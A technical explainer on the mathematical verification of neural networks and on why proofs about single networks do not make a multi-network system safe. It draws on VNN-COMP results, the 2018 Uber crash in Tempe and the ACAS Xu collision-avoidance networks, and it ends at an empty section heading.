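# Verifying and certifying systems built from several deep neural networks

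## What it means to verify one neural network

A deep neural network (DNN, or "network" for short) is a function with many layers of simple units whose parameters come from training on data. An aircraft, road vehicle or robot may contain several networks, such as one that finds objects in camera images and another that steers. Ordinary software, sensors and the physics of the machine lie between them. Verification means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Certification is a decision by an authority or assessor that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Authorities certify whole systems, while most verification tools analyze one network at a time.

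### The query

Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Verification research most often uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where the W's are tables of weights and the b's are constants. Deeper networks repeat the pattern. The only nonlinearity comes from the change in ReLU's slope at zero, so if we fix whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, the whole network is a linear function. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, usually with a very large number of pieces.

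A verification query has three parts. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, put it this way: given a set X of inputs, do the network's outputs always lie within a prescribed set Y? Tools look for the opposite, an x in X whose output falls outside Y. If they find one, it is a counterexample and the answer is "sat", for satisfiable. If they prove that none exists, the answer is "unsat" and the property holds. (Newcomers trip over this, since "unsat" is the good news.)

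Testing runs the network on samples from X. It can find a counterexample, but it can't rule one out among the untested inputs, and a box of real numbers contains infinitely many inputs. The tool SobolBox, for example, samples the input set, pushes the most extreme samples further by optimization, and reports "unsat" if the outputs it has seen stay within bounds. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A sound analysis never declares an unsafe case safe, though it may fail to decide. A complete analysis always decides, given enough time. Many useful tools are sound but incomplete, and answer "unknown" when their bounds are too loose.

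Local robustness is the property that a network's decision does not change within a small stated region around one input. An image classifier is locally robust on an image if it gives the same label to every version of that image in which each pixel value has moved up or down by at most ε. With ε = 2/255, each color value may shift by up to two of its 255 steps. The property does not require the label to be right, so researchers also report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and is proven to be robust on. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to be verifiable on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One such network labels 83.54% of the test images correctly, and its certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 is 66.04%. Both figures are lower for a network of the same design for the larger region ε = 8/255, which labels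 57.19% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

### A small example by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5. This is easy to prove by hand, because y is the distance between the two inputs and cannot exceed 1. But a program needs a procedure that would also work on a network with a million units.

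Interval arithmetic, the procedure that takes the least computation, pushes ranges forward through the network. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The second has the same range, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method has not proved the property. It has not found a counterexample either, because no input produces 2, so the result is "unknown". The bound is loose because the addition ignores that both units take the same two inputs. The first unit reaches 1 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where the second unit is 0.

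Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x1 is at least x2, the first unit equals x1 − x2, the second equals 0, and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 is at most x2, the first unit equals 0, the second equals x2 − x1, and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

This example can also be solved without splitting, by linear bound propagation, which the strongest tools rely on heavily. Instead of a lower and an upper number for each unit, the tool computes a lower and an upper linear function, which keeps some of the information about which units vary together. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the straight line joining the two ends of the curve. So the first unit is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and the second is at most (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the inputs and gives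 y ≤ 1.

Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU(z) and can serve as the lower line, but some slopes give much tighter bounds than others. Consider the function t = x − ReLU(2x − 1) for x between 0 and 1, which rises from 0 to ½ in the middle and returns to 0. To bound t from above, the tool needs a lower line for the ReLU. Slope 0 gives t ≤ x, and slope 1 gives t ≤ 1 − x, so either way the bound is t ≤ 1. Slope ½ gives t ≤ ½, the exact maximum. α,β-CROWN, a tool led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, tunes its bounds by gradient ascent, which is what the α in its name refers to.

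### Branch and bound

In larger networks the linear bounds are loose, and the error accumulates from layer to layer. Branch and bound combines these bounds with splitting into cases. The tool first computes a bound for the whole input set X and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise it picks a unit whose input could still be positive or negative and creates two subproblems, one where that input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. The unit is exactly linear in each subproblem, so the bounds tighten. The tool discards every subproblem whose bound now proves the property and splits the others again. Most tools also run an attack, typically projected gradient descent, which moves an input step by step toward a violation and projects it back into X whenever it leaves.

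Once every unit has a fixed sign, the network is linear and linear programming can solve the subproblem exactly, which makes the method complete for ReLU networks. It can also be very slow, because k units without fixed signs can produce 2^k subproblems. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to an efficient way of including the split conditions in the bound computation so that it can run on a graphics processor. When a network has only a few inputs, splitting the input box often works better than splitting units. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and units on large ReLU networks.

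### How hard the problem is

Searching for a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed solution can be checked quickly, because once the sign of every unit is specified, a linear program can determine whether a counterexample with that pattern exists. But a fast search method for all networks would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and hardly anyone expects one. Froese and colleagues list verification as "(co)NP-hard", with the "co" included because proving a network safe means showing that no counterexample exists, which is the complement of the search problem.

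A benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turns 3-SAT, the standard hard puzzle of logic, into verification queries. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the puzzle is to make at least one entry in every clause true. In the network, each variable is an input between 0 and 1, and "not x" is 1 − x. Each clause has one unit, ReLU(1 − the sum of its three entries), which is 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units. The second output adds up the tent function from above over all variables, so it is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is a solution of the puzzle.

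Linear bounds on single units are useless here without splitting. If every input is ½, each clause sums to 1.5 and counts as true, and the linear bounds around the tent function allow a value of 0 in the middle. The loosened problem therefore always has a solution, even when the formula has none, and only splitting can rule it out. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that the hardness survives random changes to the parameters, so it does not depend on such carefully chosen weights.

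Finer results bound how quickly the work must grow, but an assumption behind some of them was reportedly refuted in October 2026. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces, which a brute-force verifier can check one at a time. In a version of their paper dated September 3, 2026, Froese and colleagues showed that brute force is essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds. ETH is the conjecture that 3-SAT requires time exponential in the number of variables. On October 26, OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted it with a computer-checked proof, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported. Anthropic also announced a refutation, according to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*.

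The new algorithm for 3-SAT is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial. It leaves P versus NP unresolved, and verification is still NP-complete. But it removes the argument for two lower bounds on verification time. The first is that, for a fixed number of layers, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to the number of inputs. The second is that, for a fixed number of inputs, the exponent must grow with the number of layers. Both bounds might still be true, and the algorithm does not provide a faster verifier.

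Froese and colleagues also proved a set of W-hardness results, which suggest that having few inputs does not by itself make verification easy. The proofs translate one problem into another, and they remain valid. But to rule out an algorithm whose running time explodes only with the number of inputs, one has to assume that two complexity classes, FPT and W[1], are different. ETH would have implied this, but it now has to be assumed without ETH.

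### What the tools manage

Worst cases are a poor guide to the networks that people build. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, have five inputs and 300 units in six layers. They could have up to about 10^51 linear pieces by the formula above. When researchers first verified them, queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the log of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settles each of the first ten ACAS Xu queries in under 2.5 seconds.

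That competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. The organizers run all entries on rented machines of equal cost. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark are meant to total no more than six hours. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. When tools give different answers, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. The tool with the most points on each benchmark scores 100, and the others receive proportional scores.

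Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that seven tools made the final ranking, on 16 regular and 9 additional benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. The 2026 edition had 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of them, about 94%. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and tries linear bounds but does no branch and bound, solved 1,551, about half the winner's total.

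The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on some of the regular benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
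| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its queries let only a single pixel vary. The vision transformers are far smaller, and their proposers had already cut down their layers to make verification feasible, but 77 queries were still left open because of the networks' more complicated nonlinear functions. On traffic signs, no tool proved a single instance, and α,β-CROWN mostly showed that the networks are not robust. The percentages also don't estimate how many ordinary images a tool could handle, because for several benchmarks the proposers removed the easy cases first.

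A tool's "unsat" answer can be wrong. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT answered "unsat" to all 200 queries and received full marks, well ahead of α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark's proposers had removed the instances for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may miss unsound answers. A program that always printed "unsat" would have scored the same. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT had ten wrong results (a count that includes missing counterexamples) and NeuralSAT had 94. α,β-CROWN, the winner, had one, on SoundnessBench, a benchmark in which the proposers plant counterexamples that are difficult to find. One error in more than 3,000 answers is a good record for research software, but a proof should have no errors. The organizers eventually want tools to output proofs of their "unsat" answers.

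Rounding also causes problems, because many verification algorithms implicitly treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, whereas computers run it with limited precision. In 2025 the organizers discovered that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Two tools swapped ranks, and SobolBox's count of wrong results went from 55 to 437. Since 2026 a counterexample's input has had to meet the specification exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

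Even a correct "unsat" applies only to one network, one pass from input to output, and one stated set of inputs. CORA's developers at the Technical University of Munich call this open-loop verification. They contrast it with the closed loop, where a network controls something over time, such as a car that has to keep its distance, and each output affects the network's next input. VNN-COMP's main query format now allows several networks in a single query, but the answer still covers only the inputs that the query's author specified. That set can be very small. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 queries, which cover camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimeter.

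## Why guarantees for each network do not add up to a safe system

Suppose that a car contains several networks and that its engineers have verified every one of them. It is tempting to conclude that the car is safe. Written out in full, that argument needs five more premises:

1. Each network's specification captures what the network has to do.
2. The outputs of one network always stay inside the inputs for which engineers verified the next.
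3. Small errors stay small in the closed loop.
4. The ordinary code between the networks is right.
5. If every component meets its specification, the whole car has the property that matters, such as not hitting anyone.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) put the gap into a formula in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. Write N for a network, S for the software around it and W for a model of the physical world, so that W(S(N)) is the whole system. Let ψ be the network's specification and Φ the safety property of the system. A proof of Φ(W(S(N))) then has two halves:

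ψ(N), and for every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

A tool such as α,β-CROWN can prove ψ(N), but a network verifier can't prove the other half, which is a theorem about software and physics. That theorem has to hold for any component that meets ψ, and it doesn't involve the network's weights.

### Specifications and the ranges they cover

A controller with a few numerical inputs can have an exact specification. In one of Daggitt and colleagues' examples, a network steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind. It receives the current and the previous sensor reading of the car's distance from the middle of the road, and it outputs a change in sideways velocity. The wind shifts by at most 1 unit per step, and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The specification is that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the output differs by less than 1.25 from

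(previous reading) − 2 × (current reading).

When these numbers are put into the equations of motion, most terms cancel, and the car's next position equals the shift in the wind, minus twice the current sensor error, plus the previous sensor error, plus the network's deviation from the formula. The car is therefore at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3 units from the middle. A car within 3 units of the middle produces readings within 3.25, the range that the specification covers, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. Daggitt and colleagues obtained ψ by working backward from the safety of the car rather than starting from a property that was easy to verify.

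Nobody can formally state a safety requirement for a network that takes camera images as input. Safety requirements concern objects, distances and traffic rules, whereas the network receives pixels (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*). No equation defines the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Researchers usually verify local robustness instead, but a locally robust network can still give the wrong label. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) classes robustness as a low-level requirement, whereas a manufacturer has to show the certification authority that its product meets high-level ones.

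Even a good specification covers only a limited set of inputs, and the proof does not restrict the output for inputs outside that verified set. When one network feeds another, their proofs can be combined only if every output the first can produce, after processing by the code in between, lies in the second network's verified set. Separate teams may have chosen the verified sets for different reasons, so this condition may not hold.

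In the crosswind example, suppose that a cheaper sensor can be off by 0.5. The bound on the car's position rises to 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 3.75, and readings can reach 4.25. The proof about the network still holds, but it covers readings only up to 3.25, and beyond that the network may steer either way. Ranges can also match numerically but mean different things. A distance of 30 feet passes a check for values up to 50 meters, and the next network will process it as 30 meters. For this kind of reason, Zheng and colleagues want interfaces to specify units, coordinate systems, how long a value is valid and how unknown objects are treated.

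### Errors in a closed loop

Let x be a car's distance from the middle of its lane. At each step a controller corrects it, using a camera network's estimate, and the new distance is

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + e(k).

The number a depends on the physics and the controller. If it is below 1, the loop shrinks an existing error, and if it is above 1, the loop enlarges it. The term e(k) is the error that perception adds at step k, and suppose a verifier has proved that it is never larger than 0.1 in either direction. Starting from x(0) = 0, the worst case is an error of 0.1 in the same direction every time. For positive a other than 1, this gives

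|x(k)| ≤ 0.1·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(k−1)) = 0.1·(1 − a^k)/(1 − a).

| Steps | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 10 | just under 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| 20 | just under 0.20 | 2.00 | 5.73 |
| 40 | just under 0.20 | 4.00 | 44.26 |

If the lane leaves 1 unit of room on each side, the car with a = 0.5 stays in it forever, while the car with a = 1.1 can be out of it at step 8, even though both cars have the same network and the same proof. Reducing the network's error bound tenfold, to 0.01, only delays the second car's earliest possible exit to step 26.

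The worst case may be realistic, because successive images of the same stretch of road look alike, and a network that errs to the left on one may well err to the left on the next. If the errors were independent and evenly spread between −0.1 and 0.1, the standard deviation of x after 20 steps at a = 1.1 would be about 0.84, which is much less than 5.73 but still close to the 1 unit of room. The proof does not show that the errors are independent.

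The bound of 0.1 may also fail as x grows, because the camera then views the road from positions that the verified inputs did not include. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. A driving network trained to imitate people drifts slightly from what a person would do, reaches situations that are rare in its training data, and makes larger errors there, until it leaves the route or crashes. Comparing its planned paths with recorded human drives often misses this problem, because the recording doesn't change in response to the network's mistakes.

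By the same equation, the car can also stay safe when a network violates its specification. With a = 0.5 and 1 unit of room, the car stays in its lane even with perception errors of up to 0.5, five times the specified limit. Meeting the specification is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for safety.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) treats AI components as untrustworthy by definition and relies on the surrounding architecture to isolate their unsafe behavior. In a Simplex design, a monitor passes control to a simpler, verified controller when the learned one is no longer safe to follow. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes a different method for small networks. Engineers round the inputs to a finite grid, run the network on every point in the grid, and compare the outputs with a formal definition of the right answer. The surrounding system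 then corrects each error they found. This method does not work for camera images, because there are too many possible images and no independent definition of the right answer.

In all these designs, safety depends on whatever catches the errors. Uber's test vehicles in 2018 relied mainly on a person in the driver's seat to catch them.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a test vehicle of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, found that the software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

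NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the software's stages by function and does not specify which were neural networks. One stage classified each detected object. Another assigned the object a goal based on its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would be expected to drive along that lane. The software then predicted the object's path from its goal and earlier positions. It gave objects classified as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path.

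| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
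| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

For about four seconds, every prediction kept the pedestrian out of the car's path. Unstable labels and ignoring earlier positions each do little harm alone, but together they kept the software from predicting that she would walk across the road. Proving local robustness around each scan would not have helped, because the label changed between scans and the rule about earlier positions was ordinary code. One correct label would not have been enough either, because the design had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk and could predict such a path only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

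Uber's software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a feature Uber had added because false alarms might cause violent maneuvers. After that second, the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent the collision, so by design it planned only a gradual slowdown. The Volvo's factory-installed emergency system could also brake by itself, but it was inactive because the two systems had not been designed to work together. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for ranking their commands.

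NTSB named the operator, who was looking at her phone, as the probable cause, rather than the software. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Its one recommendation to Uber was organizational, to complete a safety management system. NTSB closed that recommendation in April 2024, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, and another developer has since acquired the Uber unit.

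Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and ran the recorded sensor data through a version from September 2018. According to Uber, the new version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The rerun doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the positions, because this version included other changes.

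### Correct parts in an unsafe whole

A system can be unsafe even if all its code is correct, because the specifications may not imply the property that matters. For example, two networks might control the traffic lights on two crossing roads. Engineers could prove that each network shows green for at most 30 seconds at a time, but both lights could still be green at once. The requirement that they never both be green relates the two outputs, so proving properties of each network separately cannot guarantee it unless someone has divided the requirement between the networks.

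Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) discuss subtler cases in driving software in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*. A planner needs a prediction of what other drivers will do, but their behavior depends partly on the plan. Suppose the software predicts that another driver will give way because the car is pulling out, and the car pulls out because the other driver is predicted to give way. The prediction and the plan then justify each other, even though neither module has sent the other an impermissible value. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that checking modules separately reaches its limits as such two-way dependencies increase.

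### Treating the chain as one network

A reasonable objection to much of this is that two networks, one feeding directly into the other, are simply a deeper network. This is true for ReLU networks, since the last linear layer of the first merges with the first linear layer of the second. A tool can then verify the pair in one query, without a separate check that the ranges match.

Verifying the networks together can take much more computation than verifying them separately. Suppose there are two networks, and the tool has to consider both signs of 20 units in each. Verifying them separately takes at most 2 × 2^20 cases, or about 2 million, while verifying them together may take 2^40, or about a trillion. Real queries rarely come near the worst case, so joint verification is a reasonable option for short chains of small networks.

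But the networks in a car form a loop rather than a chain, because their outputs move the car and so change what its sensors measure next. A tool can unroll 20 steps of that loop into one calculation, with 20 copies of every network and of the equations of motion, but the proof covers only those 20 steps. The calculation also needs a model of the sensors, which for a camera means modeling light, weather and dirt on the lens.

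Ordinary code in the system is another obstacle. It can contain rules such as "if the class has changed, ignore the earlier positions", where a tiny change in input can make the output jump. A ReLU network cannot reproduce such a rule exactly, because its output varies continuously with its input. Code can also choose which network runs, as it does in the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which has 45 networks.

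Verifying the networks together is also difficult in practice, because different suppliers may provide them and keep their weights secret, and every update to one network invalidates a proof about the combination. Avoiding these problems is a large part of the appeal of modular design. Ullrich and colleagues note that, with fixed interfaces, engineers can secure and update one module without securing the whole system again, provided that the module meets its specification. Contracts between components can make that condition precise by stating what each component may assume and must guarantee.

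### Networks trained together

Kapse (2026) observes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that an object detector in a modular design typically passes on only a box and a label, discarding context that the planner could have used. Guan and colleagues add that engineers train perception modules to score well on detection, but detection scores are only weakly related to good planning. End-to-end designs address this by training the whole learned system for the final driving task. Early ones mapped camera images directly to steering, while many recent ones keep recognizable stages. UniAD, for instance, has parts for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, all designed to produce a good plan.

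Joint training strengthens the one-network objection, because the learned part is then a single network from camera to plan. It also eliminates some handwritten rules of the kind that failed in Tempe. However, verification then requires a specification that runs from pixels to a driving plan, and nobody knows how to write one. The data passed between stages may be a list of numbers without a fixed meaning, so engineers can't easily specify what one stage must provide to the next. And since retraining can change all the stages together, a proof about one stage may no longer hold after an update to another.

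Ullrich and colleagues think that fully monolithic designs worsen the concerns about safety and explanation, because they lack stages that engineers could check. This criticism is fair for a system with no readable intermediate outputs, but less so for one like UniAD, whose tracking and prediction outputs engineers can at least inspect and test. Both designs still operate in a closed loop, where the car's actions affect its later inputs, and Guan and colleagues want developers to judge both by how they drive.

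### The case for assurance at the level of the system

In an October 2026 paper, Zheng and colleagues extend the argument to systems that contain foundation models, which are large general-purpose models of language, images or actions. They argue that robustness tests, proofs about restricted models and runtime monitoring are all useful, but that none automatically implies a safe system. In their view, a verified property of a model has practical value only once someone has connected it to the requirements of the system that uses the model.

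Under the proposal, the model would turn sensor data into an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and uncertainties that ordinary software can check, so engineers would not have to trust the model itself. They would verify the contracts and translations between components, test the assembled system against its requirements, and put a Simplex-style monitor and a verified fallback controller around the learned parts. If they replaced a model, they should need to renew only the evidence that depends on it.

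Zheng and colleagues identify four research problems. Engineers have to turn informal requirements such as "maintain a safe distance" into precise specifications, keep the scene description faithful to the physical world, combine different kinds of evidence into one claim about the system, and keep that claim valid as models and surroundings change. The research agenda starts with tasks whose results a program can check independently, then moves to realistic pipelines of several components and then to complete closed-loop systems. Direct verification of foundation models comes last, beginning with small and specialized ones. They do not make verification of unrestricted general-purpose models a condition for deployment.

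Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda, without a new experiment or worked system. Its hardest step is the scene description. They acknowledge that if the description omits a pedestrian, all the later reasoning can be formally correct and still be wrong about the actual scene. They expect testing to remain necessary wherever nobody can prove that the description matches the world. The argument for a whole system would then rest partly on proofs and partly on failure rates from tests, and they leave open how to combine the two.

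## A test case: collision avoidance with forty-five networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises turning left or right when another aircraft comes near. An early prototype used 45 small networks to choose the turns, and these networks have become one of the most popular benchmarks in verification research. From 2017 on, researchers proved many properties of the individual networks. In 2022, researchers analyzed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft and found near collisions in about a minute.

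### From one table to 45 networks

Large airliners must carry an older collision avoidance system called TCAS. Engineers of a newer family of systems, ACAS X, describe avoidance as a Markov decision process, a model in which every action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. The model penalizes near collisions and needless alerts. A program computes a score for every advisory in each encounter on a grid of possible encounters and stores the scores in a lookup table.

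For ACAS Xu, this table takes more than 2 gigabytes, which is a problem for certified aircraft computers with little memory. Researchers therefore trained a network to reproduce the scores. To get answers faster, they later replaced it with 45 networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017).

Seven variables describe an encounter between the ownship (the aircraft that carries the system) and an intruder. Five of them are inputs to a network: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two determine which network runs. One is the previous advisory, which can be "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) or a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). The other is the time until the aircraft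 lose vertical separation, rounded to one of nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. There is one network for each combination of the five advisories and nine times, which makes 45 networks.

Every second, ordinary code picks the matching network, runs it, and issues the advisory with the lowest score. That advisory helps select the network for the next second. If the two aircraft fly at the same altitude, the countdown stays at 0 and only five of the networks run.

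### What Reluplex proved

The 2017 paper "Reluplex" introduced a verification tool of the same name, which its developers used to check ten properties of the networks.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
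| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Violated |
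| 9. Nearby intruder after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

The developers judged the violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating their previous advisory. The violation of property 8 was a real disagreement with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Checking property 1 alone took about 110 hours of computation.

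None of this establishes that aircraft stay apart, as property 3 shows. It covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. They approach each other at over 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 feet sideways in that time, and a separation under 500 feet counts as a near collision. So if the aircraft are at the same altitude, every input the property covers leads to a near collision, whatever the network outputs. The proof is correct, but safety depends on the advice the networks gave half a minute earlier.

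*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls these properties sanity checks. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) adds that a human designer picks such properties without considering the closed loop.

### Searching backward from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the whole loop is safe. They chose the easiest conditions they could for the system. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately. A real system would have to handle much more, but it should at least be safe under these conditions.

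Their method changes the system slightly. As in the safety-net method for small networks, new code rounds the state of the encounter to a grid before a network runs, so nobody has to analyze the network's layers. Bak and Tran call this quantization. Tracing every encounter forward would still take far too long, so the search starts from the near collisions and goes backward:

1. Divide all possible near collisions into small boxes. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 4 boxes for position, 11 for the ownship's speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for heading. Multiplying by the 5 possible last advisories, and by 2 for whether or not the altitude difference is changing, gives 1,267,200 cases.
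2. Take one case and run the physics back by one second. The last advisory fixes the turn rate, and at a fixed turn rate the equations of motion are linear, so the set of earlier states can be computed exactly.
3. Find the grid cells that this set touches. All states in a cell round to the same input.
4. Run the network that would have been active. Its identity depends on the advisory issued one second earlier still, which the search does not know yet, so it tries all five possibilities. It keeps a cell only if the network outputs the advisory assumed in step 2.
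5. If a kept cell lies more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) from the intruder, the search has reached the start of an encounter. The quantized system can then get from a legitimate start to a near collision.
6. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with the kept states. When no states are left, nothing leads to this near collision.

If every case runs out of earlier states, the quantized system is safe. If the search reaches a starting region, Bak and Tran simulate the original system, without rounding, from a point in that region. A near collision in that simulation is a genuine counterexample. If none occurs, they halve one of the grid sizes and search again. They prove that repeating this eventually either proves the quantized system safe or finds a near collision in the original one.

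### The near collisions

With the coarse grid just described, the search usually found a near collision in the original system within a minute. In one case the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow, and 56 seconds later the aircraft are 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest either extending the range, which would probably require retraining, or adding an advisory not to turn.

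Another case is worse, because the system causes the near collision. An intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 114 and is already moving away from the intruder's path. Given the starting values, the two would pass more than 4,000 feet apart if the ownship kept flying as it was. But when they are about 54,500 feet apart, the system commands a right turn. It keeps turning the ownship right for most of the next minute, back into the intruder's path, until they are 254 feet apart.

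The problem also occurs with slower intruders. Bak and Tran found a 159-second encounter with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the near collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, and the angle giving its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

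Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so the researchers tried restricting the ownship's speed. With a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, they proved the quantized system safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It did not extend much further, and when they tested the range from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a near collision in the original system at 964.

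### What random simulation found and missed

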